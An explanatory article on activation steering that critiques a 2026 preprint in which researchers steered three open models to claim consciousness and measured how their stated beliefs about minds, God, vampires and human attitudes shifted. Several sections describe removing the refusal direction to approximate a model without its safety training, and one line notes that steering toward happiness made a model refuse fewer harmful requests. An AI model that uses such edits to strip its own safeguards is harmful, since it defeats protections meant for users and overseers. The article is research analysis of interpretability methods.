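# Side effects of steering a language model: how changing one stated belief shifts its answers on other subjects

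## How researchers change what a model says it believes

Activation steering changes a language model's answers by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the question. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) used it to make three open models say they are conscious. The same edit also raised the models' stated belief in God and vampires.

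The models' average answer on whether vampires exist rose from 0.84 to 2.12 on a scale from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"), the largest rise among 13 supernatural items. Belief in God rose less, from 4.58 to 5.01, on a scale that the main text describes as six-point and the supplement as a choice among four options. Ratings of the extent to which chatbots have minds rose from 2.41 to 6.95 out of 10, which is less strange, since the models are chatbots themselves.

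### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Of the three models in the consciousness experiment, Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, Llama-3-8B has 32 and Gemma-2-9B has 42. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It contains thousands of numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

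Layers do not replace the activation. They add to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and altering what goes on inside models, describe two blocks in each layer. The attention block fetches information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the arithmetic is a running sum:

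activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to a running sum. An experimenter can add their own list of numbers to the sum at some layer, and every later layer will process the altered sum just as it would one produced by the earlier layers alone. This requires access to the model's internals, so most such experiments use models whose weights anyone can download.

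### Building a direction from examples

Researchers usually choose which numbers to add to a model's activations by relying on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept such as honesty or sentiment corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving further along the direction means more of the concept. An early sign came from word embeddings, where taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a result near "queen". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reports much better support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, than for a strong version, in which all are. It also notes that if a representation is non-linear or spans several concepts, changing one attribute may alter others unpredictably.

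Most of the founding work on steering dates from 2023 and 2024. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) groups the methods into families, including Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) and Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky and colleagues, 2024), which take the difference between the model's activations on contrasting examples. The first papers often used a single pair of inputs. Later papers averaged over larger sets and got better steering directions, according to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 130 papers.

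The averaging method, difference of means, is short enough to state in full. The researcher writes two sets of examples that differ in one respect, say prompts that instruct the model to be honest and prompts that instruct it to lie. The model processes each example, and the researcher records the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. Averaging each set gives two mean activations, μ⁺ and μ⁻, and the direction is what separates them:

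v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Kim and colleagues built their consciousness vector this way, using replies in which a model says it is conscious and replies in which it says it is not.

Averaging cancels whatever varies at random within each set but keeps every average difference between the two sets, which may include differences the researcher didn't intend. For example, Wehner and colleagues note that telling a model to be honest may activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest", which is different from honesty. Using the same question in both halves of each pair removes some of these unintended differences, but not those that always accompany the concept.

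### Adding it, with numbers

Suppose an activation had only two numbers (all figures here are invented). Two honest examples give (5, 4) and (3, 6), with a mean of (4, 5). Two lying examples give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). Subtracting the lying mean from the honest mean gives (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8).

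Steering adds that direction to the activation x while the model runs, multiplied by a coefficient c:

x′ = x + c v

If x = (2, 1) and c = 5, then x′ = (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). A coefficient of −5 moves x in the opposite direction, to (−1, −3).

The coefficient sets how strongly the model is steered, and its values are not directly comparable across models. Kim and colleagues used 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, 32 for Gemma-2-2B and 144 for Gemma-2-9B, steering at every token in one layer near the middle of each model. These values differ largely because the models' activations differ in size, so 144 in one model need not be stronger steering than 2.5 in another. A coefficient that is too small has no measurable effect, and one that is too large degrades the text. The right value also varies by concept and prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the common practice as a compute-heavy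 grid search, in which researchers generate full replies at many strengths and keep a strength that works. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) instead raises the coefficient gradually and traces how the model's interpretations change, which gives more information than comparing one steered answer with one unsteered answer.

How much does a push along one direction move the activation along another? Cosine similarity gives the answer. For two directions a and b it is

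cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the same toy model also has directions for formal tone, for French and for boasting. Steering towards honesty with c = 5 then has these effects:

| Direction | Cosine similarity with v | Position along it before | After | Change |
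|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Formal tone (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| French (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boasting (0, −1) | −0.8 | −1 | −5 | −4 |

Each trait changes by the coefficient times the cosine similarity between its direction and the steering direction. Steering the toy model toward honesty therefore also makes it more formal and less boastful. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they appear to store even more features than that, so many feature directions overlap a little.

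The table is exact only at the layer where researchers add the vector. Later layers are not linear, so they can turn a vector at right angles to the French direction into some change in French, or cancel the effect of a large overlap. Cosine similarity is therefore a reason to expect a side effect, but it doesn't show whether one occurs or how large it is.

Researchers can also remove a direction, which deletes the part of the activation that lies along it and keeps the rest. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal subtracts only the part along the direction, so an activation with no such part doesn't change. Kim and colleagues ran a second edit of this kind on the refusal direction, which earlier work had linked to declining harmful requests.

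### Other ways to change an answer

Prompting changes the model's input text, so it affects the computation only indirectly. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, often across much of the network. Editing a stored fact changes a small, chosen part of the weights so that the model answers a particular factual question differently from then on. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights, and its effect on new replies ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

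*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering vectors usually need less data than fine-tuning and that researchers can combine them with prompts. Wehner and colleagues counted published comparisons for the wider family of methods that act on a model's representations. These methods controlled the target concept better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. Against fine-tuning, they did better in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. However, Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers proposing such methods, and prompting did better on AxBench, a thorough benchmark from 2025.

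As of 2026, Zhang and colleagues rate adding a vector as moderate in both strength and side effects. They rate targeted changes to the weights as high in strength and low in side effects, though these take much more computing. They attribute the difference to the fact that many weight-editing methods explicitly penalise changes to unrelated behaviour during training. A vector computed as a difference of means includes no such penalty, so nothing in its construction protects the model's answers on other subjects, such as God or vampires.

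### Turning a reply into a score

To find side effects, researchers ask the model the same set of questions, called a survey battery, before and after the edit. They can turn its output into numbers in two ways.

One method is to sample many replies to the same question. Replies vary between runs because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. For their questions about minds and the supernatural, Kim and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times in each condition, let it reason before answering, and averaged the ratings.

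The other way skips the replies. The researcher stops the model at the point where it would give its answer and reads off the probabilities of the answer tokens. Say a model gives the four options on the vampire question, scored 0 to 3, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The expected score is

0 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75

Kim and colleagues used token probabilities for their items from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults. This avoids sampling noise and requires one pass through the model.

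A sampled reply and a token reading can give different ratings. A sampled reply can include a paragraph of reasoning before the rating, and that reasoning may lead a steered model to the rating it gives. A token reading measures only how likely each rating is before any reasoning. It also counts only the listed options. If the model would most likely have begun "As an AI", the researcher is rescaling the small probability left for the digits, so a model that would have declined to answer still gets a score.

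An average hides the shape of the answers, too. A model that always says 5 on a ten-point scale and one that splits evenly between 0 and 10 have the same expected score. To compare whole distributions, researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i and qᵢ the probability that the model gives it, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the model's distribution of answers equals people's, and it grows when the model gives little probability to answers that people often choose. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a question and 20% say no. A model that gives yes a probability of 30% has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. If steering raises that probability to 60%, the divergence falls to about 0.09.

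KL divergence generally changes when p and q are swapped, so a study has to say which distribution comes first. In the GSS comparison, it is the human one. An option with zero probability in the model would make the sum infinite, so Kim and colleagues smooth both distributions slightly. They also use KL divergence to check for side effects, comparing a model's outputs on harmless prompts before and after removing the refusal direction. A low value means the edit barely changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

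### Stated beliefs, and what follows from them

These methods measure only stated beliefs, meaning the answers a model gives when asked what it thinks. A change in those answers does not establish whether the model also holds a belief that it would draw on when reasoning or acting.

Many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works may not be the direction the model itself uses, if it has one. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, each of which made a model write code. They add that no ground truth exists for where or how a model represents a concept, so researchers cannot look up whether a vector is the right one.

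*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) addresses the lack of ground truth by using a task that has it. A model reads a series of moves and reports the resulting state, a little like tracking a piece on a board. The rules fix what each move does to each state, so researchers can work out in advance what should follow from an edited state and check whether the model's later answers match. If they do, the edit changed something the model computes from, but if only the immediate report changes, the edit may have changed little more than the wording.

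Claims about consciousness have no such rules, but ordinary logic gives a rough guide. A side effect is any change in an answer or behaviour other than the one the experimenter set out to change, and only some side effects follow from the edited claim. A chatbot that says it is conscious has some reason to rate chatbots higher. It has a weaker reason to rate robots and computers higher, because it has granted that one machine can have experiences, and an even weaker reason to rate mountains higher. Whether it has a reason to rate God higher is arguable. Someone who accepts a mind without a brain may find a mind without a body easier to accept, but that is far from accepting that God exists.

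There is no reason for stated belief in vampires to change, because whether they exist does not depend on whether a language model feels anything. The Loch Ness monster is an even clearer case, because it would be only an unusual animal and involves no claim about minds or spirits. Yet stated belief in it rose by 0.81 on the same scale of 0 to 3. In earlier work, Wehner and colleagues similarly report that steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and that steering its awareness of gender increased its biases about age.

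The rise in the vampire ratings is therefore better evidence of an imprecise edit than the rise in the chatbot ratings, which a perfectly precise edit might also have caused. But the chatbot ratings do not show that the models inferred anything, because whatever raised the vampire ratings may also have raised them. The smallest possible change is also not always the best, since it can leave a model contradicting itself, for example by now claiming to be conscious while still rating every chatbot's mind at zero.

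## A survey experiment on models made to say they are conscious

The vampire and chatbot ratings come from a preprint that Junsol Kim, Winnie Street, Roberta Rocca, Diane Korngiebel, Adam Waytz, James Evans and Geoff Keeling uploaded on 30 July 2026. Five of the seven work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team. The preprint had not gone through peer review when Live Science reported on it in *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*.

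AI companies try to stop their chatbots from claiming to be conscious, partly because such claims can feed delusions in vulnerable users. Kim and colleagues wanted to know what else changes when those claims do. Their narrower March study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), tested whether suppressing the claims also damages Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and know. The July preprint uses the same three models and adds the consciousness vector, the questions about the supernatural and a large set of questions on values and feelings.

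Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B each answered in three conditions: unmodified, with the refusal direction removed as a stand-in for the same model without its safety training, and with the consciousness vector added. The preprint's title says that steering "restores" human beliefs, but none of the three conditions used a model from before its safety training, so the claim that training removed those beliefs is an inference from the two edits.

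### Building and choosing the vector

Kim and colleagues built the vector from 3,096 prompt-response pairs that Chua and colleagues had collected for a 2026 study of models that claim to be conscious. Each pair is labeled 1 if the response affirms consciousness and 0 if it denies it. In one affirming example, the question is whether the model experiences anything when processing a request, and the response is that there is something it is like to think through a difficult prompt. In a denying example, the question is whether the model is conscious, and the response is that a large language model is not sentient. These two examples differ in their questions as well as their answers, so the difference between the averages may capture more than consciousness.

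The researchers used difference of means on 2,472 pairs to compute one direction for each layer and token position, and held back 624 pairs for testing. The supplement describes five token positions at the end of the user's turn, while the main text mentions only the last content token.

That left many candidates, and the researchers narrowed them down in four steps:

- They kept a direction only if a linear probe, a simple classifier that sorts activations by where they lie along the direction, could tell affirming from denying pairs at least 95% of the time on held-back data.
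- They added each surviving direction at several strengths and kept the combinations that raised the model's ratings of its own mind by 2 to 7 points out of 10. A smaller rise would be hard to measure, and a larger one risked the model giving the same number every time.
- They ranked what remained by probe accuracy multiplied by the size of the rise.
- Working down the ranking, they took the largest coefficient that kept the model within 4 percentage points of its normal score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

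The chosen layer was 14 in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. The supplement lists the strengths searched for Llama-3-8B as 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, but the final coefficient, 2.5, is not among them.

Kim and colleagues picked vectors because they raise a model's ratings of its own mind, so a rise in those ratings only confirms that the edit worked. They did not pick vectors for their effect on answers about mountains or ghosts. They also favoured strong effects, and the main results describe one strength per model, so those results do not show whether weaker steering would have changed the self-ratings without changing the other answers.

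### The questions

The researchers collected ratings of minds with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010 to measure how readily people attribute minds to things that aren't human. It has five questions on technology ("To what extent does a car have free will?"), five on animals (such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions) and five on natural things (such as whether the wind has intentions). Kim and colleagues added three questions about chatbots and three about humans, for a total of 21. Each answer is a number from 0, "not at all", to 10, "very much".

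The original questionnaire also contains 15 control questions about features that are not mental, such as how lethargic the average camera is, according to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* (Hortensius, Kent and colleagues, 2021). Someone who rates everything high will rate these high too. The 21-item version has no such controls.

Five more questions on the same scale ask the model whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent, or a person, and whether it has a soul. Each comes with a short definition. Sentience, for instance, means being able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and being a person means having a stable identity over time.

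One question is about God, and another 13, from the polling company YouGov, are about supernatural beings and practices, from ghosts and werewolves to karma and hypnotism. The last battery has 95 items from the General Social Survey, which the researchers scored from token probabilities.

The human comparison for the IDAQ comes from 500 US residents recruited by the survey company Dynata in May and June 2023. Kim and colleagues reported in March that they set soft quotas for demographic groups, weighted the sample to match census data, and dropped people who rushed or gave implausibly uniform answers. The respondents did not answer the three questions about human minds.

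### Ratings of minds

The table gives the average over the three models. Values marked "about" are averages of the models' separate means.

| What the models rated | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own minds (0–10) | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots (0–10) | 2.41 | about 4.4 | 6.95 |
| Technology (0–10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things (0–10) | about 2.3 | about 4.3 | about 7.0 |
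| Animals (0–10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans (0–10) | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| Belief in God (1–6) | 4.58 | about 4.8 | 5.01 |
| Supernatural belief (0–3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 |

The side effects of steering were about as large as its intended effect. The models' ratings of their own minds rose by 4.87 points, and their ratings of cars, computers and television sets rose by 4.94. Ratings of natural things rose by about 4.7 and ratings of chatbots by 4.54. All three categories started at about 2 and ended at about 7. If the models had been reasoning from the claim that they are conscious, their ratings of chatbots should have risen most and their ratings of natural things least.

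Steering also brought the category averages close together. Without steering, they range from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans; with steering, they all lie between 6.82 and 7.54. A steered model rates the minds of the wind and the ocean about as highly as human minds, and rates animals above humans. A general tendency to give answers near 7 would produce the same pattern.

Removing the refusal direction had weaker effects and preserved more of the original order, with technology lowest, animals higher and humans highest. In March, Kim and colleagues had found similar gains from removal: 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology, 2.32 for natural things and 1.62 for animals. Those gains were nearly the same whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

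Humans are the exception, with an estimated steering effect of −0.04 points on ratings of their minds (95% confidence interval −1.22 to +1.14) in the supplement's statistical model. The preprint interprets this as a sign that the edits affect attributions of mind to everything except people. But humans were already rated 7.00, roughly the level to which steering moved everything else, so their rating would have stayed about the same whether or not the edits affect attributions of mind to people.

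The edit also raised the models' scores for traits other than consciousness when they answered about themselves, although the examples used to make the vector were labelled only for consciousness. Scores for being conscious rose by 4.57 points, for having a soul by 4.87 and for being a person by 5.52. Scores for being an agent rose least, by 4.05.

### God

The scores for belief in God probably come from a different General Social Survey question than the one printed in the supplement. The printed question, *godchnge*, offers four answers, from "I don't believe in God now, and I never have" to "I believe in God now, and I always have". The scores are on a scale of 1 to 6, which matches the survey's *god* question, whose six answers range from not believing in God to knowing without any doubts that God exists. One model also averaged exactly 5.00 in every condition, which fits a model choosing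 the fifth of six answers each time.

On that reading, the unmodified models already averaged 4.58, between "I find myself believing in God some of the time" and believing with doubts. Steering raised the average to 5.01, almost exactly belief with doubts. Coding the 2,336 substantive answers in the 2022 survey from 1 to 6 gives an unweighted average of about 4.66, so on this measure the unmodified models were closer than the steered ones to the American average. The 2018 answers average about 4.87, which is nearer the steered models. These averages leave out a lot, though, because half of the 2022 respondents chose the top answer, having no doubts.

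The size of the effect also seems to depend a good deal on the question. In March, Kim and colleagues reported that removing the refusal direction raised belief in God by 2.94 points on the four-answer question, converted to a 0-to-10 scale, or 29% of the scale. In July, the same edit to the same models raised it by 0.33 points on the 1-to-6 scale, or 7%.

### Vampires, reiki and hypnotism

Ratings for all 13 supernatural items rose under both edits. The next table gives the average ratings from 0 to 3, where 1 means "probably does not exist" and 2 means "probably does exist". The last column gives the share of British adults who told YouGov that each thing at least probably exists or is real (*38% of Britons believe that ghosts could exist*).

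| Item | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | British adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 8% |
| Werewolves | 0.84 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 8% |
| Witches | 0.89 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 21% |
| Astrology | 1.11 | 1.64 | 2.15 | 23% |
| Crystal healing | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 17% |
| Magic | 1.17 | 1.64 | 2.16 | 19% |
| Telepathy | 1.23 | 1.64 | 2.09 | 30% |
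| Ghosts | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 | 38% |
| Loch Ness monster | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.05 | 12% |
| Communicating with the dead | 1.27 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 20% |
| Karma | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.15 | 38% |
| Reiki | 1.52 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 60% |

Belief in vampires rose most because it started lowest. Under steering, every item ended between 2.05 and 2.16, so the size of each rise depended almost entirely on the item's starting score. Belief in hypnotism, which is a real practice, rose by only 0.29 and ended at the same level as belief in vampires.

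The unmodified models drew some of the same distinctions as people. Like the British respondents, they rated vampires and werewolves lowest and hypnotism highest. Steering erased those distinctions. On average, the steered models rated all five creatures slightly above "probably does exist". Few people hold this combination of beliefs, although the paper's title refers to human beliefs. Only 3% of the British respondents thought all five creatures at least probably exist, and the figure for the eight practices was 4%.

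The effects of removal varied more. It raised stated belief in vampires by 0.70 but in the Loch Ness monster by only 0.10. This difference would make sense if removal mainly affected claims about minds and magic, though werewolves and vampires are harder to fit into that account because claims about them are no more about minds than claims about the monster are.

The confidence intervals in the supplement are narrow. For vampires under steering, the rise of 1.28 has an interval of 1.21 to 1.36. This interval is based on 300 repetitions per condition, 100 from each of three models with one vector each, so it measures how repeatable the result is in these models and provides little evidence about others. The supplement also gives a second estimate of the overall rise in supernatural belief, 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 4. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimate, 0.91 on a scale of 0 to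 3, though both are clearly above zero.

### Values, feelings and hope

For the comparison with Americans' attitudes, Kim and colleagues began with all 7,136 variables in the GSS database. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, sort the questions by type, and they kept attitude questions in five subject areas. They used only questions with survey answers from 2000 or later for most areas, and from 2011 or later for religion. This left 95 questions, but the areas' counts add up to 96 because one question belongs to two areas.

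They scored each item in two ways. One runs from −1 to +1 and records whether the model's answer goes for or against what the question measures, such as hope. The other is the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. The gains below are reductions in that divergence, so a positive number means the model's answers moved closer to people's.

| Area | Items | Example | Gain from removal | Gain from steering |
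|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 5 | I would endure all things for the one I love | +1.48 | +1.42 |
| Feelings | 28 | I feel that I'm a person of worth | +0.33 | +0.89 |
| Religion | 42 | Do you believe in religious miracles? | +0.22 | +0.83 |
| Hope and optimism | 12 | In uncertain times, I usually expect the best | +0.29 | +0.63 |
| Freedom | 9 | How much freedom do Americans have today? | +0.10 | +0.60 |

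Pooled over all 95 items, the gain was +0.314 from removal and +0.828 from steering, and only the freedom gain from removal was too small to distinguish from zero. The pooled gain from steering is almost twice the gain of about 0.44 in the earlier yes-or-no example of KL divergence. The gain does not measure how far from people the steered models remain, and a model can also gain by spreading its probability over more answers without coming to favour the popular one.

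The items are narrower than the names of the areas suggest. Four of the five questions under "values" are about making sacrifices for a loved one, and the fifth asks about accepting a relative's marriage to someone of another religion, so they only weakly support the abstract's mention of "moral values". Four statements about optimism appear under both feelings and hope, with different variable names. Some of the religion items ask about life history instead of attitudes, such as whether the respondent had a bar or bat mitzvah or how often they went to services at about age 11. A language model's answers to those items aren't beliefs, so if they move closer to the human distribution, the model's made-up biography has only become more typical.

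The religion, feelings and hope results are still harder to dismiss than the vampire ratings, because many items are worded in opposite directions. For example, "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way" both measure optimism, so a model that agreed with everything would give contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues report that steering made answers more positive overall, with higher stated satisfaction, hope and optimism.

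### Tests of reasoning about other minds

In people, thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other minds are closely related abilities. Changing what a model says about its own mind might therefore damage its understanding of other minds, and the preprint tests this with two benchmarks.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) introduced MoToMQA, a set of true-or-false questions about short stories, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. In one story, a man notices that a colleague keeps speaking for Marta, a shy new designer, and suggests that she raise it with HR. One theory of mind question is whether he wanted to help her, and a factual question of similar difficulty is whether he told her to go to HR. The harder questions nest up to six mental states, as in what one person believes another wants a third to know.

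The other benchmark is HI-ToM (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023). In its stories, characters move objects between containers, leave the room and sometimes lie to each other, and the model has to say where one character thinks another thinks an object is. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes five questions per story, ranging from where the object really is to questions with four levels of nested belief. Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing gets about 6.7% right.

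| Test | Accuracy, unmodified | Change after removal (points) | Change under steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, Theory of Mind | 78.6% | −1.43 | −4.29 |
| HI-ToM | 40.5% | +0.17 | −6.83 |
| MoToMQA, factual | 87.6% | +1.43 | −0.48 |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 0.00 | −2.11 |

The abstract states that the shifts in belief occur without impairing Theory of Mind. The results support this for removal but not for steering, which lowered HI-ToM scores by 6.83 points (confidence interval −10.14 to −3.53, p < 0.001), a loss of about a fifth of the models' advantage over guessing. The supplement contradicts itself on this point, since its text reports no significant change on any of the four tests, while the note under the table lists steering on HI-ToM as an exception.

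The other Theory of Mind result doesn't support the claim either. MoToMQA has only 70 Theory of Mind questions, and the interval around the drop in its score runs from −11.41 to +2.83 points, so there could be no loss or a serious one. The MMLU score could not have fallen far, because the researchers had chosen the coefficients to protect it.

The drop on HI-ToM is less clear. The stories involve many moves and containers, and the score combines the nested questions with the plain question about where the object is. The steered models may have become worse at keeping track of a story, without a specific loss in their understanding of other minds. Separate scores for each level of nesting would help distinguish the two.

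Whether the models reasoned before answering may also matter. The methods section describes step-by-step reasoning on every item, but according to the table's note, these scores were obtained without it. In March, with reasoning, Kim and colleagues found that removal lowered the HI-ToM score by 4.17 points (p = 0.063), compared with a rise of 0.17 in July.

News coverage followed the abstract's account. Live Science reported that the models' ability to infer human thoughts was completely unaffected, and it quoted the AI researcher Nell Watson, who was not an author, calling the intact social reasoning the study's "most unsettling detail". Social reasoning stayed intact under removal but not under steering.

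### How the authors interpret the results

Kim and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models a human-centred view of minds. In their account, a model that has learned to deny that it is conscious also becomes less likely to attribute minds to animals, rivers or gods, because its representations of these things are connected. They support this by measuring the angles between directions inside Llama-3-8B.

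They worry most about animals, because there is good evidence that many animals have minds, whereas they think it fairly harmless for a model to deny that the ocean has one. They cite 2025 work by Caviola and colleagues in which models had to give life-saving medicine to either a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models responded more than people did to information about each patient's mental abilities, and favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. If ratings of animal minds affect such choices, lowering the ratings could change who gets the medicine. However, Kim and colleagues did not test any decisions, and Street and Keeling told Live Science that the effects on decision-making need further study.

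Their concern about religion is pluralism. Most people hold some spiritual belief, and a model that plays such beliefs down may be bad at discussing religion or explaining what people value. The authors accept that suppressing belief in witches or werewolves might be appropriate, but expect disagreement over which beliefs to suppress. The God question gives this concern little support because the unmodified models were already close to the American average, but the 42 religion items support it better.

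They also suggest that training models to deny consciousness may leave them with gloomier dispositions, because steering raised hope and satisfaction. This is their most speculative claim. The survey measures what a model says about its mood, and a vector built from first-person reports of rich experience could easily also make the model talk about itself more cheerfully.

The authors also suggest that the models have an "AI-centric" bias, favouring things that resemble themselves, because both edits pushed ratings of chatbots and technology furthest above the human averages and raised ratings of animals least. But ratings of animals started about two points higher than those of machines, so they had less room to rise. Ratings of natural things rose almost as much as those of machines, even though natural things resemble a language model less than animals do.

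Discussing earlier chatbots that had seemed self-aware, Keeling told Live Science that human-like answers are no surprise if you push a model hard enough into thinking like a human. The same could apply here, since a vector that makes the model write as a person would raise claims to consciousness, belief in God and hope together, even if none of them depended on the others. Watson pointed out that these are small open models and that companies may tune their most advanced ones quite differently.

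The researchers' main caveat is that the similar shifts produced by the two edits do not establish that a model's view of its own consciousness drives the other changes. The July abstract begins from training that stops models attributing consciousness to themselves, whereas in March Kim and colleagues had described this suppression as a by-product of training against malicious use. They based that description on finding that only 6 of the 260 harmful requests they examined presupposed anything human-like in an AI. This is weak evidence about the training itself, since the requests came from public research collections and not from the developers' data.

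To test the causal claim, researchers could remove the refusal direction while keeping the model's claims about itself unchanged, and see whether its other ratings still rise. The experiment unintentionally came close to this with Gemma-2-9B. After removal, the model's rating of its own consciousness stayed near zero (0.00 to 0.15), but its ratings of animal minds rose from 2.92 to 4.12.

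## What the shifted survey answers do and do not show

Steering could have changed what the models say about minds, gods and the future in particular, or it could have changed how they answer questions of any kind, for instance by making them say yes more often or favour high numbers. Only the first kind of change would support Kim and colleagues' view that a model's claims about itself are entangled with a wider set of beliefs. Their published tables help distinguish the two, though some comparisons need a little extra arithmetic.

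### Distance from human ratings

The 500 Americans who answered the questions about minds gave animals an average of 6.25 out of 10, chatbots 2.57, natural things 2.36 and technology 1.86. The preprint's main figure describes both edits as raising the models' ratings toward those of people. Subtracting the human averages from the models' averages, which Kim and colleagues do not do, gives a different picture:

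| What they rated | Human average | Distance, unmodified | Distance, refusal direction removed | Distance, consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 2.21 | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 0.16 | 1.82 | 4.38 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 4.63 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 4.96 |
| Mean distance | | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The unmodified models' average ratings were close to people's for every category except animals, with the other three falling inside the 95% confidence intervals around the human averages. The preprint's results section reports this, but its discussion section says that safety-trained models rate all four categories below the human level. Steering overshot the human average in every category. It brought only the animal ratings closer to people's, and removing the refusal direction brought them closer still.

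The steered models distinguished less between categories, which also made their answers less like people's. With human minds included, the gap between the models' highest and lowest averages fell from 5.1 points to 0.7. Among the four categories that people rated, the gap is 4.4 points for people, 2.2 for the unmodified models and 0.7 for the steered models. These gaps, too, come from subtracting the published averages.

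The ratings are also evidence against the idea that the vector only makes a model write as a person would. A model imitating an average American would rate the minds of cars and computers near 2, but the ratings were near 7.

### Results for each model

These averages combine three models that behaved very differently. Each cell below gives the score before any edit, after removing the refusal direction, and with the consciousness vector added.

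| Question | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness (0–10) | 5.34 → 6.29 → 7.61 | 1.88 → 7.56 → 7.28 | 0.00 → 0.15 → 5.98 |
| Chatbots (0–10) | 5.65 → 6.41 → 7.20 | 0.75 → 4.54 → 6.59 | 0.83 → 2.16 → 7.04 |
| Technology (0–10) | 4.84 → 5.78 → 7.14 | 0.82 → 3.81 → 7.14 | 0.01 → 1.25 → 6.02 |
| Natural things (0–10) | 5.73 → 6.52 → 7.32 | 0.76 → 4.66 → 7.36 | 0.41 → 1.61 → 6.33 |
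| Animals (0–10) | 6.23 → 6.63 → 7.35 | 3.02 → 5.99 → 8.04 | 2.92 → 4.12 → 7.21 |
| Humans (0–10) | 6.91 → 7.27 → 7.58 | 6.64 → 7.96 → 6.79 | 7.72 → 7.77 → 6.84 |
| Belief in God (1–6) | 4.13 → 4.66 → 4.41 | 5.00 → 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.55 → 4.82 → 5.48 |
| Supernatural belief (0–3) | 1.73 → 1.95 → 2.06 | 1.10 → 1.82 → 2.01 | 0.78 → 1.12 → 2.27 |

Before any edit, Llama-3-8B rated its own consciousness above the middle of the scale and rated animals almost exactly as people do. The low ratings that Kim and colleagues attribute to safety training come mainly from the two Gemma models.

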